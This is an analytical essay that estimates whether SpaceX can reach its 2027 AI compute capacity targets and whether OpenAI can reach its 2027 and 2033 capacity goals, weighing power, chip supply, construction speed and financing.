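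SpaceX raised its target in October. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that Musk was "highly confident" of adding 10 GW in 2027 and would be surprised by a total below 13 GW. The table compares both targets with SpaceX's recent pace.

| Period | GW added | GW a month |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2026 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| July–September 2026 | 0.3 | 0.10 |
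| October–December 2026, SpaceX's forecast | 0.8–1.3 | 0.27–0.43 |
| 2027, August target | 6–8 | 0.50–0.67 |
| 2027, October target | 10–10.5 | 0.83–0.88 |

SpaceX would have to build five to seven times as fast as it did last summer to meet the August target, and more than eight times as fast to meet the October one. If it meets its own forecast for the current quarter, it will already have achieved much of that increase in speed.

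### Power, heat and chips for SpaceX

SpaceX's capacity figure leaves out cooling and other site loads, so it is close to IT power. At a PUE of 1.2–1.4, another 6–8 GW of capacity would need 7–11 GW of facility power. The low end falls to 6 GW if the servers peak at 83% of their rated power, as H100 servers do. On the same assumptions, a total capacity of 13 GW would need 13–18 GW, so the 15 GW of power and cooling that Musk expected in August might not be enough for the October target.

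Heat isn't a serious obstacle, apart from the extra electricity that chillers need on the hottest afternoons.

Finding enough electricity for the whole expansion is harder. SpaceX's gas plant at Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines in February 2026 to 69 in July, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. That added about 0.7 GW in five months, or roughly 17 MW per turbine. Supplying 6–11 GW would take 350–650 similar turbines, and Southaven received them at a rate of about 100 a year.

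SpaceX can also use gas engines, larger turbines and the grid, and it can install equipment at several sites at once. In November, Knuhtsen and colleagues identified a little over 8 GW of power for its sites. After allowing for the power that cooling uses, 8 GW of generation would support 5.7–6.7 GW of computers, or about 5.3 GW if SpaceX kept as many spare generators as OpenAI's Shackelford County campus does. That is close to the bottom of the August target and about half of what the October target requires.

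The national figures are another reason for caution. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power only about 3 GW of AI computers across the United States at the end of 2026. If SpaceX powered most of its 2027 additions this way, it alone would have to install two or three times that amount in a year.

Batteries will help with reliability. Colossus 2 is getting 5.9 gigawatt-hours of them, enough to supply 1 GW for about six hours. They can temporarily replace the output of a broken turbine, but something else still has to generate the energy they store.

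The August target would take between a sixth and a third of the AI chips the world is likely to make in 2027. One buyer could get that many, but it would have to outbid nearly everyone else. Musk said in August that SpaceX had an understanding with Nvidia to receive "a very significant percent" of its GPUs in 2027. He also said that memory was the current limit, with output growing by about 20% a year and demand by 200%. Knuhtsen and colleagues had told clients in June that suppliers were discussing an additional order of 5–10 GW for 2027. This makes the understanding with Nvidia more believable, although neither company has published an order of that size.

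SpaceX said on its October call that it was bringing about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips online each month. One transcript gives 20,000 in a later answer, but Cape Fear Advisors calculates that only 200,000 fits SpaceX's capacity forecast. At 1.4–2.0 kilowatts per chip, the monthly total is 0.28–0.44 GW. A year at that rate would add 3.4–5.3 GW, so SpaceX has to speed up further to reach even 6 GW.

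Meeting the October target would strain Nvidia's ability to supply its other customers. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's purchases for its 2027 plans would equal 29–58% of Nvidia's current annualized revenue, compared with 16% for Nvidia's largest direct customer now.

### How fast SpaceX builds

SemiAnalysis's case for the plan rests mainly on SpaceX's building record. SpaceX's AI company, xAI, built the 300 MW Colossus 1 in 122 days and the first 200 MW of Colossus 2 in six months, both by converting existing buildings. The company has also started a new building at Colossus 2, nicknamed MiniHard, which counters the objection that it needs an existing building to start with. MiniHard's frame started going up in March 2026, and SemiAnalysis expected the building to reach 450–500 MW about five months later. SemiAnalysis expects another new building, on a former gun range in Mississippi,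 to take about four months.

Adding 6–8 GW would take 12–18 buildings the size of MiniHard. SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction in early November, and at those speeds it could finish that capacity by spring and still have time for two more rounds of construction in 2027. The difficulty is running so many projects at once. SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its Memphis sites, partly to house construction workers. It has also offered employees a 20% pay premium for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Both measures suggest that skilled workers are scarce nearby.

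Epoch AI's site data show slower progress than SpaceX's statements. Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 at 340 MW and had Colossus 2 at 946 MW in June, for a total of 1.29 GW, close to the 1.4 GW that SpaceX reported at the end of that month. By late November, Epoch AI's total had reached about 1.6 GW, while SpaceX had forecast roughly 2–2.2 GW for the end of October. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to be at only 1.53 GW in February 2027, which would bring the two sites to 1.87 GW, well below the 2.5–3 GW that SpaceX forecasts for December.

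That gap doesn't prove that SpaceX is behind, because its figure includes chips that may not be running yet, Epoch AI's estimates have a wide margin of error, and SpaceX may also have chips at smaller sites. But if the gap persists, a forecast of how much AI work SpaceX can do should use Epoch AI's figure.

### Whether SpaceX can pay

How much money SpaceX needs in 2027 depends on the cost of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. Cape Fear Advisors makes a low estimate of that cost from SpaceX's spending forecast for the last quarter of 2026, and a high estimate from its AI spending to date, which includes spending on unfinished sites. SemiAnalysis assumes $50 billion per gigawatt.

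| Cost per GW | Cost of 6–8 GW | Cost of 10–10.5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| $22.5 billion | $135–180 billion | $225–236 billion |
| $34.5 billion | $207–276 billion | $345–362 billion |
| $50 billion | $300–400 billion | $500–525 billion |

The lowest row is probably too low, because SpaceX leases some equipment and had not yet paid for some of what it bought. Even so, all of these sums are far above what the company has spent before. Its capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). It had $100 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, after its stock-market listing and a $25 billion bond sale. Capital spending in the second half of 2026 should come to $55–60 billion, so SpaceX will start 2027 needing new money unless its customers pay very quickly.

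SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors that new computing capacity was paying for itself in less than a year. Musk guessed that Rubin systems would bring in $30–50 billion a year per gigawatt, the same range that SemiAnalysis gives for rental prices. At $30 billion a year, a gigawatt that cost $22.5 billion would repay its cost in nine months, and one that cost $50 billion would take 20 months. Revenue from sites that open early in 2027 could pay for sites that open late in the year at the lower cost, but SpaceX would have to borrow for most of them at the higher cost.

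SpaceX's contracts make it harder for the company to borrow. SemiAnalysis says that Anthropic and Google can cancel their deals with 90 days' notice, and it expects Microsoft to accept similar terms because they carry so little risk for the customer. If rental prices fell in mid-2027, SpaceX could lose customers while it still owed money for the chips, which puts its lenders at risk too. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to let SpaceX pay for chips later, but it infers this from SpaceX's decision to buy only from Nvidia.

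*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, an August case study by Epoch AI, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at leading AI companies. Anthropic rents most of its computing, and its revenue has grown extremely fast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annual rate of revenue was approaching $45 billion in May, nearly twice the roughly $24 billion a year it was spending on computing. By contrast, SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion, three-quarters of its capital spending, and it then forecast that capital spending would about double in the fourth quarter.

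Investors seem to doubt the schedule. Gerut reports that analysts expected SpaceX's capital spending to reach $197 billion in its 2028 fiscal year and its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Depending on the cost of a gigawatt, $197 billion would pay for about 4–9 GW, so the analysts were forecasting something like the August target, but a year late. In August SpaceX's shares were below their listing price, which makes it more expensive to raise money by selling more of them. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) quotes an S&P analyst who attributed part of the weakness to doubts that AI infrastructure would earn enough to justify its cost.

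### The verdict on SpaceX

Physical law doesn't rule out either target, and the August target is within the world's supply of chips. SpaceX has perhaps a 45% chance of adding 6 GW in 2027, about a 30% chance of reaching 10 GW in total, and about a 10% chance of reaching 13 GW. These odds are judgements about installed chips, and the odds for working capacity are lower.

SpaceX's report for the end of 2026 will be the first good test. If the company reports a total of 3 GW, that would show it can already add more than 0.4 GW a month, and the odds of it adding 6 GW in 2027 would rise to well above even. If the total is below 2.2 GW, the odds would fall to about one in five. By July 2027, satellite images should show frames or roofs for nearly all of the promised capacity, since even SpaceX takes four or five months to finish a building after that stage.

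### OpenAI's forecast for 2027

OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in each of the past two years, to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI interprets "low double-digit" as perhaps 12 GW at the end of 2027, which would require capacity to grow by a factor of 2.5 each year. That growth rate is lower than before, but OpenAI would be adding far more equipment.

The forecast starts from a figure that is almost a year old, but OpenAI's current capacity can be estimated. At the end of 2025, the sites where Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a user had a combined IT power of about 1.13 GW, or 59% of the capacity OpenAI disclosed. The latest estimates for those sites and newer ones total about 2.65 GW. If Epoch AI's list still covers 59% of OpenAI's capacity, OpenAI now has roughly 4.5 GW. This estimate is rough because Microsoft shares several of the sites and some of the entries are months old.

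OpenAI's spending leads to a similar answer. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that Microsoft charges OpenAI about $14 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, $50 billion would cover an average of 3.6 GW, which matches steady growth from 1.9 GW to 5.3 GW over the year. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites put OpenAI at 5–6 GW by the end of 2026. OpenAI would therefore have to add about 5–7 GW in 2027 to reach 10–12 GW.

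Most of the Stargate sites will open too late to provide all of that. Excluding the New Mexico campus, which has no gas supply, the four large unfinished sites have a planned capacity of 5.9 GW and are due to be completed in late 2028. Abilene's first building opened about 16 months after construction began. At that pace, the four sites will open their first buildings between late 2026 and mid-2027. If they then add capacity steadily until late 2028, they will be running 2–3 GW at the end of 2027. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin might add up to another gigawatt for OpenAI. Together, these sites would raise OpenAI's capacity from about 4.5 GW now to 6.5–8.5 GW.

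OpenAI has to rent the rest from its partners. In October 2025 it signed a $250 billion contract with Microsoft, which SemiAnalysis estimates covers about 7 GW. That estimate is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's own price of $14 billion a year per gigawatt. At that price, 7 GW would use up the $250 billion in about two and a half years. Over five years, the same money would pay for an average of 3.6 GW. The contract also covers some capacity that OpenAI already uses, such as the Fairwater sites, so adding the full 7 GW to the total above would double-count that capacity.

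Microsoft has since signed binding contracts for more than 10 GW of data centres, at a cost of over $300 billion, but SemiAnalysis expects them to provide capacity only in late 2027 and 2028. Microsoft is the largest supplier of rented computing to OpenAI, but it also wants much of the new capacity for itself, so the two companies compete when computing is scarce. Microsoft can sell access to OpenAI's models to its own customers, which SemiAnalysis estimates could earn about seven times as much per gigawatt as renting the computers to OpenAI.

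The definition of OpenAI's capacity therefore matters. The 1.9 GW figure probably excludes computers that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. Epoch AI estimates that including them might raise OpenAI's total by 25%. If they were included, OpenAI could report 10 GW while renting only 8 GW.

Heat and the world's chip supply shouldn't stop OpenAI's plan. An additional 5–7 GW is about 11–21% of likely chip output in 2027. OpenAI's partners buy most of the chips, so OpenAI doesn't have to find the money for them in advance, but it does have to pay rent. At $14 billion a year per gigawatt, the rent is $140 billion a year for 10 GW and $168 billion for 12 GW.

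Those bills would use up OpenAI's longer-term budget. Suppose its plan to spend about $600 billion by 2030 covers the five years from 2026. If OpenAI reached 10 GW at the end of 2027 and then stopped growing, it would spend about $580 billion by the end of 2030, or about $675 billion if it stopped at 12 GW. So either the rent per gigawatt will fall, the budget will rise, or OpenAI expects to grow very little after 2027.

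The forecast is possible but will probably come true late. OpenAI has about a 40% chance of using 10 GW by the end of 2027, excluding what Microsoft sells directly, and about an 80% chance by the end of 2028. The 2027 chance would fall to about 15% if none of the four Stargate sites had a working building by July 2027. It would rise above 50% if OpenAI signed a contract to rent several gigawatts in buildings that already had roofs and power.

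### Meeting both 2027 plans

SpaceX and OpenAI will compete for the same supplies. SpaceX's August target needs 6–11 GW of facility power and OpenAI's forecast needs another 5–7 GW, for a total of 11–18 GW. Together, the two plans would take a quarter to a half of the AI chips the world is likely to make in 2027, and most of the new power that the American grid and on-site plants are likely to provide that year, before counting demand from other buyers.

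The chance that both succeed is therefore lower than 18%, the product of 45% and 40%, unless a general boom expands supply for everyone. SpaceX might even help OpenAI indirectly. SemiAnalysis thinks Microsoft could rent 3 GW from SpaceX, which would leave Microsoft with more of its own capacity to rent to OpenAI. A combined total for the companies would then have to include those 3 GW only once.

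### Altman's 250 gigawatts by 2033

The 250 GW figure is best read as an unfunded ambition. Press reports in 2025 attributed it to Altman as an internal goal, but the agreements OpenAI announced that year covered only 26 GW of chips. It is unclear whether Altman still has this goal. His more recent wish to add a gigawatt a week by about 2030 is on a similar scale, but OpenAI has since cut its planned spending by more than half.

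Growing from 1.9 GW to 250 GW in eight years is an increase of about 132 times, or 1.84 times a year. OpenAI has been growing faster than that, by about three times a year, but 250 GW is half of average American electricity generation. Even if the sites drew only 60–80% of their capacity on average, they would use 150–200 GW. The table shows what steady growth at 1.84 times a year would require.

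| End of year | Total GW | GW added that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 2027 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 2028 | 12 | 5.4 |
| 2029 | 22 | 10 |
| 2030 | 40 | 18 |
| 2031 | 74 | 34 |
| 2032 | 136 | 62 |
| 2033 | 250 | 114 |

OpenAI is ahead of this path and will probably stay ahead until at least 2028. This is weak evidence that it can complete the plan, because a growth rate compares a company with its own past size, while suppliers have to deliver actual chips and generators. Tripling from 0.6 GW took 1.3 GW of new capacity, which OpenAI could get by outbidding other customers. In 2031 it would need to add as much capacity as all the world's chip factories can now supply in a year, and in 2033 more than three times as much, so by then it could grow only if the whole industry grew too.

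The world could in principle make enough chips. The EUV machines expected by the end of the decade could make chips for about 200 GW a year, so OpenAI's 114 GW would use more than half of their output. More machines will arrive by 2033, but chipmakers would have to start building new factories by about 2028 because construction takes so long.

Heat would not rule out 250 GW either, since OpenAI could spread the capacity over fifty 5 GW campuses. Supplying the electricity and building the campuses would be much harder. Even in 2030 the American grid will probably add only a little over 20 GW of accredited capacity a year, so OpenAI would have to rely on on-site plants and other countries for most of the 114 GW. In the final year it would also have to open the equivalent of about fifty campuses of the size planned for Fairwater Wisconsin in 2028. The industry has until 2033 to expand and nothing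 rules out growth on that scale, but somebody would have to pay for it years in advance.

### The bill for 250 gigawatts

At Nvidia's figure of $50–60 billion per gigawatt, the whole plan would cost $12–15 trillion. The last year would cost $5.7–6.8 trillion, about six times the AI industry's spending in 2026 and 17–20% of current American GDP. If costs fell to $22.5 billion per gigawatt, the lowest estimate for SpaceX, the last year would cost about $2.6 trillion.

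Epoch AI's study of Anthropic found that the company could expand quickly by renting capacity from much larger companies. That finding is about immediate growth, so it offers little reassurance about OpenAI's plan for 250 GW. OpenAI also rents capacity, but the companies it rents from would need to be several times larger than they are now to supply that much. They are already close to the limit of what they can fund from their own earnings. In June Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to draw down savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding.

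Lenders might still provide the money if AI earned enough. To recover $50–60 billion per gigawatt over five years, 250 GW would have to bring in $2.5–3 trillion a year before paying for electricity or staff. SemiAnalysis estimates that selling access to the best models today brings in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, 250 GW would bring in $25 trillion a year, nearly a quarter of the world's current economic output. Customers could pay that only if AI had made the economy much larger. Prices would more likely fall as computing became less scarce, and lenders would have to judge years ahead how far they would fall.

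The 2033 goal is therefore more vulnerable to a lack of financing than to physical limits. OpenAI probably has a 2–3% chance of reaching 250 GW by then, mostly because AI might speed up economic growth dramatically. The strongest evidence that OpenAI could reach the goal would be chipmakers starting enough new factories by 2028 to make at least 300 GW of AI chips a year, with OpenAI or its partners committed to buying a large share.

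OpenAI's budget will provide evidence sooner. If the company keeps to $600 billion and has about 12 GW at the end of 2030, it would need to multiply its capacity by 2.75 in each of the following three years, adding about 159 GW in 2033 alone. If the budget still looked like that in 2028, the 2033 date would be almost impossible to meet.
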